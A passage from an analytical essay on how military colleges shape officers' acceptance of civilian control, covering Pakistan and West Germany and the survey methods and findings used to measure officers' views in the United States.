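India's army inherited the same British training and low opinion of politicians, but has stayed under civilian control. Shah attributes the difference to Pakistan's ethnic divisions, its weak ruling party and an army that developed faster than civilian institutions under the threat from India. He told The Friday Times that a poor opinion of civilians is not enough to cause a coup, because officers must also believe that a coup is a legitimate way to change the government. A college can affect that belief. A Times Higher Education review of his book, *The Army and Democracy*, suggests that he gives too little weight to money, since the military has large economic interests to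 protect. Both explanations could be right, because an officer with land and a pension at stake may find it easy to believe that the country needs the army as its guardian.

### West Germany's citizens in uniform

West Germany planned its new army to prevent this attitude. In October 1950 fifteen experts met secretly at Himmerod, a monastery in the Eifel hills, to discuss rearmament. Their memorandum already contained the basic ideas of *Innere Führung* (roughly "inner leadership"), according to *Innere Führung und Staatsbürger in Uniform im Wandel*, from the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Wolf Graf von Baudissin, a former major, developed these ideas from May 1951 in the office that became the defence ministry. Eva Högl, a former parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, writes in *Staatsbürger in Uniform* that German forces were never again to become a "state within the state".

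The central idea is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform. The Bundeswehr's regulation on Innere Führung derives this from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Basic rights bind members of the armed forces everywhere and at all times, so soldiers have a particular duty to the values behind those rights. A German soldier can vote, and may disregard an order that violates human dignity. The doctrine therefore applies to how a sergeant treats recruits as well as to what a colonel hears in a lecture. It also has support outside the classroom that Pakistan's lecture on the constitution lacked, because any German soldier can complain to the parliamentary commissioner without going through a superior.

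The Bundeswehr has never attempted a coup, and Shah cites it as a military that has internalised political subordination. It is hard to tell how much the doctrine contributed, because defeat had discredited the old officer corps, allied troops were stationed in the country, and West Germany screened its first senior officers before appointing them. Under these constraints, the army might have obeyed the civilian government regardless of what its schools taught.

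The historian Sönke Neitzel argues that the "tribal cultures" of particular branches bind soldiers together more effectively than abstract values do. Janke (2021), in *"Citizens in uniform" or "German warriors"*, replies that comradeship doesn't by itself contradict the constitution, and that soldiers can be loyal to both. This is usually true, but the two loyalties can conflict when a soldier has to report a comrade, and Janke doesn't say which would win. Abusive units are a related worry. Ethik und Militär's *Innere Führung und soldatisches Ethos in der Diskussion* (2021) includes an article by Rolf Pohl on violent rituals, sexual assaults and right-wing extremism in the Bundeswehr. Such cases prove that the doctrine fails to reach some soldiers, but the army might still be worse without it.

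Germany does at least check, through studies by the Bundeswehr's own research centre. *Innere Führung in Zahlen* (Dörfler-Dierken and Kramer, 2014) reports a survey of the armed forces on the doctrine, and *Armee in der Demokratie* (Steinbrecher, Biehl and Leonhard, 2025) examines the extent, causes and effects of political extremism in the ranks. Even a very low rate of extremism would not show that Innere Führung worked unless researchers also knew what recruits believed when they joined.

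### Did the colleges cause the ambition?

In Brazil, Peru and Pakistan, officers had intervened in politics or despised politicians before the college in question taught its first class, so the colleges cannot simply have turned obedient officers into plotters. They may still have turned a general dislike of politicians into a plan for governing, spread the plan among officers who would otherwise have disagreed, and made carrying it out feel like professional duty. The case for this is strongest in Brazil, where the military's behaviour changed after the college opened. In Pakistan the college probably helped to preserve an existing belief. In Peru the evidence is too thin to show much more than that the college encouraged some officers to think about reform.

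The obvious test is to compare graduates with officers of the same rank who never attended. This is almost impossible in Pakistan, because the NDU's rules mean that nearly every general is a graduate. Where some senior officers skip the college, an evaluator should find out what both groups thought beforehand, because ambitious officers may seek out a political course. Statistics on academies and coups across many countries have the same problem.

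Good syllabuses should be read with the same suspicion. Shah contrasts the NDU with Bangladesh's National Defence College, which gives several sessions to the constitution, elections and parliament. Bangladesh's military had installed a front government of technocrats in 2007, then yielded power to the main parties after failing to remove their leaders. The better syllabus may have made Bangladesh's officers more obedient to civilians, or civilians may have been able to insist on it only because the generals had already lost to the parties.

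## Measuring whether officers hold the norm

A syllabus shows what a college wants officers to believe, but an evaluator has to question officers to find out what they do believe. Asking them whether they support civilian control would reveal almost nothing, because nearly all of them know the approved answer. Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*, describes an American military that "universally expresses support for civilian control" but that, in his view, spent the 1990s finding ways around it.

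### Knowledge tests

An exam is the cheapest way to test officers. A typical question might be, "A governor has called out the National Guard for state duty. Who commands it?" The answer is the governor, and an officer who doesn't know that can only guess. If each question has four options, a class that knows nothing will still average about 25 per cent.

A low score is useful because officers can't follow a rule they have never learned, but a high score is much less informative. An officer who plans to deliberately delay carrying out an order needs to know exactly what the law allows, and might score very well. The answer key can also be wrong, as it would be if a school graded officers using the army's phrase about rejecting "immoral" orders.

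### The Triangle Institute survey

In most surveys of their beliefs, officers agree or disagree with a list of statements. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn directed the best-known American example in 1998–99 for the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of scholars from three North Carolina universities. As they explain in The National Interest's *The Gap*, they and their colleagues surveyed about 4,900 people in three groups: officers picked for advancement, influential civilians, and the general public. They reached the officers through academies, university officer training, staff and war colleges, and the Capstone course. Brooks and Grewal (2022), in *Twice the Citizen*, count 2,901 officers and cadets in the sample.

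War on the Rocks reports that 53 per cent of the public agreed with the statement that high-ranking civilians, rather than high-ranking officers, "should have the final say on whether or not to use military force". People could disagree with this statement for different reasons. Some may think generals know best. Others may think the decision belongs to Congress as a whole, or may have pictured a young political appointee at the Pentagon instead of the president.

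The questions about leaks were better, because they described particular circumstances. The survey asked when a member of the military may acceptably leak unclassified information to the press. Kohn gives the answers of active-duty officers, leaving out cadets:

| A leak is acceptable when | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exposes a policy that may lead to disaster for the country | 39 | 55 | 6 |
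| It may prevent a policy that will cause unnecessary casualties | 30 | 65 | 6 |
| It discloses something morally or ethically wrong | 28 | 65 | 7 |
| The chain of command is ignoring a crime | 26 | 70 | 4 |
| A superior orders it | 17 | 76 | 7 |
| Never | 41 | 49 | 10 |

More officers would accept a leak about a policy they thought disastrous than about a crime their superiors were ignoring. Yet the policy leak is the worse breach of civilian control, because civilians have the right to choose a bad policy, but nobody has the right to cover up a crime. An evaluator who combined these answers into a single "leaking score" would miss this difference.

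The survey is most famous for its questions on advising and insisting. It asked whether military leaders should be "neutral, advise, advocate, or insist on having their way" on various matters when civilians are deciding whether to use force. At least half of the active-duty officers chose "insist" on four of them:

- setting rules of engagement, which govern when troops may open fire
- ensuring that clear political and military goals exist
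- developing an exit strategy
- deciding what kinds of military units to use

Kohn has no doubt that "insist" meant trying to compel civilians to accept the military's recommendation, but many of the officers he and Feaver later briefed disagreed with their interpretation. The four matters are also rather different. A general who insists that the president state a goal still lets the president choose it, while a general who insists on particular units takes a decision away from the president. An officer who had learned Huntington's theory might insist on the units, because they seemed to be a military matter, and advise on everything else.

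Kohn is probably right about many of these officers. In discussions with hundreds of them, he and Feaver heard officers openly defend the stronger view, arguing that civilians knew too little about war and that senior officers could have averted Vietnam by speaking out. One very senior officer was surprised that his juniors thought generals could "insist" on anything in the Oval Office. But the discussions can't show what share of those who ticked "insist" held the stronger view. The easiest remedy is to ask a dozen officers to explain each question in their own words before the survey begins.

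Another item has the same fault. Forty-nine per cent of active-duty officers said they would leave the service if its senior leaders did not "stand up for what is right in military policy". That could mean giving the president frank advice in private, which the norm requires, or fighting the president in public, which it forbids.

The survey also found that 64 per cent of officers called themselves Republicans, up from 33 per cent in 1976. An officer who votes Republican for thirty years and never mentions it at work has kept the norm of nonpartisanship, so party identification is a poor measure of how far the norm has decayed, though it is often used as one. Feaver and Kohn concede that they asked nothing else about partisanship, so they had no systematic evidence on whether officers who identified with a party were more active on its behalf.

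### Scales and reliability

An officer may misread a question or tick the wrong box, so researchers combine several questions into a scale. They then check whether the scale is reliable, meaning that an officer whose beliefs haven't changed would get about the same score again. A reliable scale can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that shows 75 kilograms every time for someone who weighs 70.

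One check is to give the same officers the same questions a few weeks later. A cheaper one is to see whether officers who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1. If a scale has *k* items, and the average correlation between them is *r*, alpha is roughly

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, a two-item scale has an alpha of 0.46 and a six-item scale has an alpha of 0.72. Many researchers want at least 0.7 before they compare groups. Judging an individual officer would require a much higher alpha, and a promotion board shouldn't use such a scale anyway, since officers who knew about it would have a strong reason to lie.

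A high alpha can mislead, because if every item has an obvious approved answer, officers will answer them all alike whether or not they hold the norm. A low alpha may only mean that officers hold some parts of the norm and not others, so it is safer to score the parts separately.

Brooks and Grewal distinguish between constraining civilians by appealing to the public or other elites, contesting their decisions by insisting that military preferences prevail, and limiting their authority by claiming whole subjects for the military. They find that people who consider military culture superior to civilian culture are more likely to favour such actions. Asking officers about society's morals may therefore keep them from simply giving the approved answer, because they may not recognise the question as a test of their obedience. In the Triangle survey, 75 per cent of officers agreed that civilian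 society would be better off with more of the military's values and customs. But many officers could agree and still obey, so the question can't replace direct ones.

### Scenarios

*Army Officer Reasoning* (2016), a questionnaire for British Army officers, shows how a scenario test works, although it deals with battlefield ethics rather than civilian control. Officers read four dilemmas and have about 40 minutes for the whole survey. In one, the enemy has captured two of Major Smith's soldiers. Smith holds a prisoner who knows where they are, and his sergeant major wants five minutes with the man. Officers rate nine possible actions from good to bad, then pick the best three and the worst three. They also rate and rank sixteen reasons Smith might have in mind.

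The reasons are the most useful part because they distinguish officers who follow a norm from those who fear punishment, even though both might treat the prisoner equally well. One reason is that the prisoner has rights, and another is that Smith might lose his command if headquarters found out. A version for civilian control could describe a general who has just lost an argument about a withdrawal. The possible actions could range from starting the withdrawal that day, to asking for a second legal review, to calling a friendly senator.

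Scenarios can also measure how officers respond when norms conflict. On a questionnaire, officers can agree with both "respect human rights" and "obey civilian leaders" without noticing that the two can clash. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021) examined what happens when they do, using an experiment within a survey of Liberia's armed forces. In this kind of experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of a question, so any difference in the average answers beyond chance comes from the version. An evaluator could randomly assign half a class to read about an order from a Republican president and the other half to read about the same order from a Democrat. If the two halves answered differently, that would reveal some partisanship in the class without any officer having to admit to it.

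Officers can still give the approved answer without holding the norm, since most can see that Smith should not "turn a blind-eye". Each dilemma also takes several minutes, so a test can cover only a few situations, and the answers may depend on a detail the evaluator thought unimportant. Officers also judge what Smith should do while sitting safely at a desk, so their answers may not show what they would do in his position.

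### Conjoint designs

In a conjoint design, respondents choose between profiles whose features vary at random. Officers might read about two generals who each opposed a president's decision, and say which behaved more professionally. The profiles would vary in whether the general objected privately or to a newspaper, how quickly he carried out the order, which party the president belonged to, and whether the policy later succeeded. Each officer would compare perhaps six pairs.

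Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers choose generals who objected privately 62 per cent of the time and generals who went to a newspaper 38 per cent of the time, a gap of 24 points. Suppose also that the gap is 35 points when the policy succeeded and only 13 when it failed. Officers are then forgiving the general who went to the press because he turned out to be right, so they don't fully accept that civilians have a right to be wrong, though few of them would say so in answer to a direct survey question.

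The method protects officers a little, because someone who picks the general who leaked can always say that another feature decided the choice. But an average penalty of 24 points could mean either that most officers mind leaks slightly or that a minority mind them a great deal. Combining features at random can also produce generals so odd that officers stop taking the exercise seriously.

### List experiments

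A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without any of them stating it. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024), in *Following Orders or Following the Oath*, used one in a survey of 1,470 cadets. An earlier working paper from the project, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above* (2020), says the method measures "true preferences", which is a little strong because the method can't show what any one cadet believes, only how common a view is in the group.

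The following example uses their sample size, but the statements and other numbers are invented. Half of the 1,470 cadets see four harmless statements, such as "Every officer should learn a foreign language." The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one: "An officer may quietly delay a lawful order that he thinks is wrong." Cadets report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

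Chance decides which list a cadet gets, so the two halves should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. If the first half endorse 2.10 statements on average and the second half 2.45, the extra statement accounts for the difference:

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35 per cent of cadets.

The estimate is imprecise, because the cadets' opinions about foreign languages and the rest add noise. If the standard deviation of the counts, which measures how widely they spread around the average, is 1.0 in each half of 735 cadets, the margin of error is

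1.96 × √(1.0²/735 + 1.0²/735) ≈ 0.10.

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 25 to 45 per cent. If all 1,470 cadets had answered a direct question, and 28 per cent had said yes, the margin of error would have been about 2 points. A direct question to about 80 cadets would have been as precise as this list experiment with 1,470.

The evaluator accepts this loss of precision to get candid answers. The direct estimate of 28 per cent is precise, but it is wrong if some cadets are hiding their views. The two estimates differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on that difference, so they don't show that 7 per cent of the cadets lied, and there may have been no concealment at all. Halving the margin would take four times as many cadets, or 5,880, which is more than West Point has.

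The problem gets worse when an evaluator compares groups. If half of the 1,470 cadets had taken a course and half had not, the course would have to change the estimate by about 20 points for the evaluator to be confident that it had any effect. Most courses are unlikely to have an effect that large, so a list experiment is better for finding out whether a college has a hidden problem than for testing whether a course fixes it.

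A cadet who agrees with all five statements has to write "five", which reveals the answer the method was meant to hide, so the designer should include harmless statements that few people would endorse together. Careless cadets who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, and that difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent.

### Who gets to ask, and who answers

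Researchers can't survey officers at a college without its permission. In 2020, West Point "allowed" a survey that Winkie (2020) called unprecedented in the Military Times article *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns*. According to the article, one of the survey's three authors was an army major who taught at West Point. Having an insider on the team probably makes permission easier to get, but cadets may wonder whether they are answering a researcher or the academy. Colleges that expect embarrassing results can refuse, so the published surveys may come disproportionately from colleges that are more confident about what a survey would find.

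Samples tend to be small. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) is based on a little over 1,200 officers and cadets surveyed between 2017 and 2020, and one of the three surveys that Brooks and Grewal use had only 275 veterans. Refusals can distort the results more than small samples do, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for them. Suppose 1,000 officers receive a questionnaire, 300 return it, and 10 per cent of those admit that they would slow-roll an order. If 25 per cent of the 700 who ignored it would also slow-roll the order, the true figure is about 20 per cent.

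Officers also have to believe that their answers are confidential. The British questionnaire puts the officer's name on a removable cover sheet, and a code number links the sheet to the answers so that researchers can contact people who agree to an interview. But the form also asks for age, regiment, type of unit, current role and operational tours. A battalion normally has one adjutant, so an adjutant might well realise that these details could identify them even without the cover sheet.

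### Records of conduct

Civilians care most about what officers do, but service records are an incomplete measure of it because they depend on who was caught and whether anyone objected. In 1998 two Marine officers received reprimands under Article 88, which in military law prohibits contemptuous words about the president and other high officials. The next year, Kohn recounts, a television presenter at a military ball in New York joked about President Clinton's lack of integrity, and a crowd of mostly officers, including 20 generals, "went wild", which their service records would not show.

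Serious evasion can go unpunished too. In 1994 the head of the navy discussed with senior commanders how to manipulate the navy's budget and pace of operations to force his priorities on the defense secretary's office and Congress. A memo about the conversation reached the press, but no civilian in authority called him to account. Another officer privately admitted to Kohn that his job was to persuade Congress to restore a billion dollars that civilians at the Pentagon had cut. A count of reprimands would miss both men. It would also make officers look worse under a strict defense secretary than under a lax one, even if they behaved better.

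Reprimands are too rare to show whether a course works. Suppose one officer in 5,000 receives a reprimand each year, and a course halves that rate. A group of 500 graduates would then receive about one reprimand every twenty years instead of one every ten. The military's reputation is not a reliable measure either. In 1998, 68 per cent of the public thought military leaders would at least sometimes try to avoid carrying out orders they opposed, but few of them can have had any way of knowing.

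The advice officers give is a more promising record. Kohn quotes a Marine officer who wondered why the answer was always 25,000 army troops, whether the task was enforcing peace in Bosnia, evacuating the United Nations from there or invading Haiti. An evaluator with access to the planning papers could count the workable options in each and check whether the troop estimates changed with the task. Most such papers are secret, though, and officers who offer only one option may honestly believe that nothing else would work.

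Schools can produce their own records by running exercises. Someone playing a minister rejects the staff's advice on the second day, and observers note whether the officers offer another option, how soon they start on the new plan, and what they tell someone playing a journalist. The officers know that observers are watching, so the exercise shows only whether they can behave properly when they want to.

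## What surveys of cadets and officers have found

Most American cadets and officers accept the norm of civilian control when researchers state it in general terms. Agreement falls when researchers ask about a particular order, and some people's answers change with their party loyalty.

### The West Point survey

In December 2019 and January 2020, Brooks, Robinson and Urben surveyed second- and third-year cadets at West Point. Both of their journal articles use this survey, with 1,468 cadets in *What Makes a Military Professional?* and 1,470 in *Following Orders or Following the Oath*. Urben told Military Times (2020) that, at least in the army, West Point teaches these norms more thoroughly than officers' later schooling. The cadets had therefore probably heard the approved answers recently.

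For the first article, Brooks and colleagues compared cadets' beliefs with two parts of Huntington's model: the division of labour between civilians and officers, and the ban on party politics.

The researchers found five patterns of belief among the cadets. Those they called orthodox held Huntington's norms, unorthodox cadets held different ones, inconsistent cadets mixed the two, and noncommittal cadets avoided taking a firm position. The fifth group, about a quarter of the cadets, had "motivated norms". They followed the rules when it was convenient and dropped them when the rules clashed with their party loyalties. Such a cadet might object to a general who praised a Democratic candidate but not to one who praised a Republican.

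The motivated quarter is the most worrying result, because a norm that gives way to party loyalty fails when the other party wins an election. The unorthodox cadets may be less of a problem. A cadet who thinks civilians are entitled to question how the military runs a war disagrees with Huntington, but understands civilian control better than one who thinks they aren't.

Answers to some questions suggest that many cadets regard military experience as a qualification for governing. Urben reports that 57 per cent agreed that the defense secretary should have served in uniform to be respected. She takes this to imply that a secretary who never served doesn't merit respect. But a cadet could think service helps a secretary gain respect and still intend to obey one who never served. Half of the cadets also agreed that it is good for the country when more retired generals and admirals serve as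 cabinet secretaries or senior political appointees.

The following figures come only from the 2020 working paper, which had not yet passed peer review when Military Times reported them:

- 28 per cent of cadets indicated that they wouldn't "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions".
- 11 per cent thought that civilian policymakers should take the blame for whether the country wins or loses its wars.
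- 13 per cent thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media.
- 57 per cent identified as Republicans and 24 per cent as Democrats.

Urben considers the answers about blame and social media a success for West Point, but the answer about blame is harder to interpret. It is good that few cadets are ready to say politicians lost the war, as much of the Vietnam-era military did. However, civilians who choose a war ought to bear much of the responsibility for how it ends, and a cadet who disagrees may believe that wars are the military's business.

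Cadets' answer to the social media question shows that they know the rule, but many have seen people break it. Urben reports that in surveys of war college students and academy cadets, a third said their active-duty friends had made or shared rude or disparaging comments about the president and other elected leaders. This happened under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Many respondents could be describing the same officer, so the result doesn't mean that a third of officers do this.

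### Orders that threaten democratic traditions

The West Point researchers suspected that cadets might hide their views, so they used a list experiment, which conceals individual answers. With their answers concealed, many cadets supported following civilian orders, even orders at odds with democratic traditions. Brooks and colleagues suggest that partisanship may have influenced the answers. They call the wider pattern "selective endorsement", in which cadets endorse a norm as long as it doesn't conflict with their party identity. Selective endorsement is much the same idea as motivated norms, but it describes the behaviour instead of sorting cadets into groups.

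Military Times does not make clear whether the 28 per cent figure comes from the list experiment or a direct question. If it comes from the list experiment, it could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction.

A larger problem is that nobody can mark the answer right or wrong without knowing whether the orders were lawful. If they were unlawful, officers had to refuse them, and the 28 per cent were wrong. If they were lawful, the 28 per cent gave the answer that Urben defended in 2025, and the cadets who would resist were breaking the norm. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above* presents the cadets' preference for following orders as "concerning", but a reader who shares Urben's later view should be less concerned. Adding the word "lawful" or "unlawful" to the question would make the answers possible to judge. Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer, made a related criticism,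 calling the question "vague" because it reveals little about what cadets would do if they received a doubtful order.

### Unlawful orders

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst put a clearer question to 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025) reports that 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent didn't know, and 2 per cent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80 per cent as understanding their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law against contrary orders. The poll covered troops in general, not just officers. Carpenter and Santoso do not explain in their article how they recruited respondents, so it is hard to judge how well the sample represents the force.

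When asked to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter of the troops described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians. More troops cited international law than American law. A few expected new American laws to permit things that are now illegal, and one wrote that troops would not have to obey such laws. That respondent accepts the duty to refuse unlawful orders, but would let troops decide which laws to obey.

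Far fewer troops would refuse a specific order. Between a third and a half, depending on the order, were willing to disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. So for each of these orders, at least 30 per cent of the troops accepted the general duty but did not say they would act on it. Some of them may have assumed that lawyers had approved the order. Carpenter and Santoso mention the pressure to obey and how little training most troops receive in the laws of war.

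The order of the questions also made a large difference. Of the troops asked about bombing a city before any discussion of unlawful orders, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who first had to think about the duty to disobey. If half of the 818 received each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 13-point gap. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey that order by 8 points, which is only just outside the same margin. The poll cannot show whether either effect lasted longer than the questionnaire. But a school that tests its graduates by asking about the duty to disobey before the bombing will make them look more willing to refuse than they are.

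Some troops said they would disobey by confronting their superiors, while others said they would create a diversion, go absent without leave or become "violently ill". A soldier who pretends to be ill avoids committing the crime but leaves someone else to commit it. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter concedes that it is "murkier" whether the troops would actually disobey.

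Whether service members disobey an unlawful order may depend on who else objects. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, 2026) describes an experiment on how American service members respond to a president who acts against democracy. Some remained committed to following orders, and others were open to disobeying. A message supporting democracy from a bipartisan Congress made participants more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a message from military leaders had no effect.

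Congress has lawful authority over the military, so troops who give its views more weight than those of generals are applying civilian control. This looks discouraging for military schools, where officers do much of the teaching, but it would be more dangerous if generals could easily persuade troops to disobey a president.

### Lawful orders that officers think wrong

Senior officers' answers are much harder to reconcile with civilian control. Just Security published a survey of 221 students at three of the five American war colleges, conducted from August 2020 to May 2021. The students were lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, with about twenty years' service, and 74 per cent were from the army. Just over 87 per cent believed that generals and admirals can sometimes disobey a lawful order that is immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. Just over a third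 thought they would have a moral obligation to disobey and resign publicly.

The survey also asked officers to imagine that they were the senior military adviser and that civilians had rejected their advice. It told them to assume that each policy was lawful and that they were confident in their own assessment of it.

| Policy | Likely or very likely to resign (%) |
|---|---|
| Using the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55 |
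| Killing the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52 |
| Interning all citizens originally from "high-threat countries" | 43 |
| Using interrogation methods that resemble torture | 39 |
| Starting an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36 |

The last row is the most troubling for civilian control, although it has the lowest figure. An officer who resigns rather than help one faction is at least defending nonpartisanship, but the decision to go to war clearly belongs to civilians, even when they decide badly. Another 24 per cent saw an even chance that they would resign over the war. Respondents were told to assume that their assessment was right, which real officers never are, so the survey removed one of the best reasons for deferring to civilians, which is that the officer may be wrong.

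The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how many officers would defend disobedience. It appears to come from a question that first quoted General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supporting "disciplined disobedience", and officers may have been reluctant to contradict him. The question also asked only about orders they considered immoral, so the answers don't show that they would disobey orders that were merely unwise.

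When asked what they would do before resigning or being fired, about 66 per cent of respondents said they would go around the chain of command. The questionnaire described this as going over the decision-maker's head to a superior official. A general who appeals from an assistant secretary to the secretary still leaves a civilian in charge. Slow-rolling, or deliberately delaying, the order is a real breach of civilian control, and about 35 per cent supported it. About one in five said they would take active steps within their organisation to undermine the order.

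Only 18.4 per cent of the students at the three colleges replied, and officers with strong views about dissent may have been more likely to reply. Thirty-five per cent of the 221 respondents is about 77 officers. If none of the other 980 or so students would slow-roll an order, the true share would be about 6 per cent. Even that minimum, which assumes honest answers, would mean dozens of officers in one year's classes at colleges that educate most future generals.

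Braver's study of a military college also suggests that such beliefs are influential and that officers who hold them cite the Constitution to support them.

### Sending troops to a protest

In 2022, researchers gave 137 officers at the Naval War College and 800 American voters the same two scenarios. In one, supporters of the losing candidate surround the Wisconsin State Capitol after a close presidential election in 2028. In the other, police shoot a protester and a week of unrest follows. The researchers randomly varied whether the protesters were Democrats or Republicans. They asked whether respondents would support the president sending soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, with the governor's permission.

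Across the two scenarios, 67 per cent of voters supported sending the soldiers, but only 23 per cent of officers did. The officers wanted the police to deal with the crowd. They were not especially sympathetic to the protesters, since 64 per cent of officers would give the police military-style equipment, compared with 53 per cent of voters.

Some officers may have reached this view by mistake. Several contacted the researchers to say that federal law forbids such deployments, but the law has large exceptions, and the researchers had written the scenarios to fall within them. Officers with this misunderstanding might refuse a lawful order because they believed the law required them to refuse. The survey can't show how many would, because it asked only whether officers supported a deployment, and an officer who opposes one can still lead it competently.

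Almost all the naval college officers agreed that military leaders should not go public when civilians ignore their advice. Among the war college students who answered Just Security's survey, about 53 per cent preferred to resign quietly, and only about 18 per cent supported sending a public letter first. So officers mostly agree that they should not air their disagreements in public, even though many of them would do more than advise.

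### Where party makes a difference

The political scientist Ole Holsti surveyed senior officers attending the war colleges between 1976 and 1996. According to Urben, the share who called themselves independents fell from 46 per cent to 22 per cent over that period, and 74 per cent identified with a party in 1996. In *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?*, Holsti (1998) attributes the growing gap between military and civilian leaders largely to officers' identification with conservative Republicanism, though the two groups' views had started to converge on some issues.

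These figures do not show that individual officers became more partisan, because the officers at war college in 1976 and 1996 were different people. Most of the 1976 officers had probably joined in the 1950s, under the draft, while most of the 1996 officers had probably joined after it ended in 1973.

The West Point results suggest that about a quarter of cadets apply the norm differently depending on party. At the Naval War College, officers supported sending troops at nearly the same rate whichever party the protesters belonged to. Only about 68 officers read each version of a scenario, so the margin of error on the difference between versions is about 14 points. If a quarter of the officers had wanted troops only against the other party's protesters, support would have differed by about 25 points between the two versions, and the researchers would probably have noticed, but they could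 easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

Both results could be correct. The naval college officers were older than the cadets, and opposition to using soldiers against protesters may be a stronger norm than the norms the cadets abandoned. The most partisan officers may also have skipped the survey, since only about a fifth of the naval college students replied.

The survey of 221 officers could have helped settle this, since it ran during the last months of Trump's first term and the first months of Joe Biden's. But the war colleges agreed to take part only if the researcher did not analyse the answers by party, race or sex. One dean feared political reprisals against the college. The questionnaire asked whether a president's politics would change officers' views on disobedience, but Just Security did not publish the answers. It is therefore unclear whether the officers who would slow-roll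 a Republican president's order would do the same to a Democrat's.

### Why one survey cannot show what a school did

A single survey records what people believe at one time, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a school's teaching from the beliefs students already held when they enrolled. In Air University's example, the share of officers who are Republicans doesn't prove that military training made them Republicans.

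Commenting on the West Point survey, Urben credited the school's teaching for the cadets' good answers. Jim Golby, a former instructor there, thought the cadets who put orders ahead of democracy had most likely arrived with that attitude. Either may be right, but the survey does not show whether the school was responsible for the good answers or the bad ones, because the researchers did not question the same cadets on arrival.

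Comparing junior and senior officers has the same weakness. At the Naval War College, 13 per cent of officers with more than twenty years' service supported sending troops to the Wisconsin protest, compared with 28 per cent of those with less. Officers may learn over time to keep soldiers away from protests. But those who disagree may also leave or miss promotion, or the longer-serving officers may have held this view when they joined.

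Events can change survey answers within days. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes a survey conducted from 9 to 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Over those two weeks, the share of Americans with military training who wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points. A college that surveyed its students at the start and end of a short course during the same period might have credited its teaching with a change that the bombing had caused.

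## Separating the effect of schooling from who enrols

A college can partly avoid the problem of sudden news by surveying its first-year cadets and its seniors in the same week. But if, say, 50 per cent of first-years and 68 per cent of seniors agree that civilians may reject sound military advice, some or all of that 18-point difference could still have nothing to do with the curriculum.

Age, departures and different intakes could all explain part of the gap, as with the junior and senior officers at the Naval War College. The seniors are about three years older than the first-years and applied three years earlier, perhaps under another president. Cadets who dislike the academy's values are probably more likely to leave, so the seniors could support those values more than the first-years do even if the academy changed nobody's views.

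### Adding civilian students

Evaluators can deal with ageing by putting the same question to students at ordinary universities. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that agreement there rises from 48 per cent among first-years to 52 per cent among final-year students. Ageing then accounts for about 4 points, and the academy's apparent effect is

(68 − 50) − (52 − 48) = 14 points.

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the academy, the cadets would have changed by the same 4 points as the civilians. Similar starting levels don't guarantee that, because an 18-year-old who wants to be an officer may spend the next few years reading military history and talking to soldiers even at a civilian university. People who applied to the academy and narrowly missed a place would make a better comparison group, since they wanted the same career. But the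 academy would have to help researchers find them, and some will have joined the military by another route.

The calculation also ignores the cadets who left. Suppose a fifth of entrants leave before the final year, and only 30 per cent of them agreed with the statement when they arrived. The first-year figure of 50 per cent mixes these leavers with the four-fifths who stayed. If *x* is the starting level of those who stayed, then

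0.8*x* + 0.2 × 30 = 50, so *x* = 55.

The cadets who reached the final year therefore rose from 55 to 68, a gain of 13 points rather than 18. Subtracting the civilians' 4 points leaves an effect of 9 points. More than a third of the original 14-point effect came from cadets leaving before the final year.

Civilian students drop out too. If a fifth of them did, and 44 per cent of those had agreed at the start, the remaining civilians started at 49 per cent and rose by 3 points, which brings the academy's effect back up to 10 points. An evaluator who knows how many cadets left, but not what they believed, can still calculate a range for the effect. If between 10 and 50 per cent of the cadets who left agreed at the start, and the civilians' rise is kept at 4 points, the effect is between 4 and 14 points, before allowing for sampling error.

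### West Point, ROTC and civilian universities

Andrew Bell, a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross, has compared real cadets with a civilian group, although he asked about protecting civilians in war rather than obeying a civilian government. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (Bell, 2024), which uses IHL to mean international humanitarian law, the law of war, describes surveys of 1,126 trainees on three routes to becoming an American army officer. West Point takes four years, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes three months. All three teach the same rules, but West Point spends many more hours on them.

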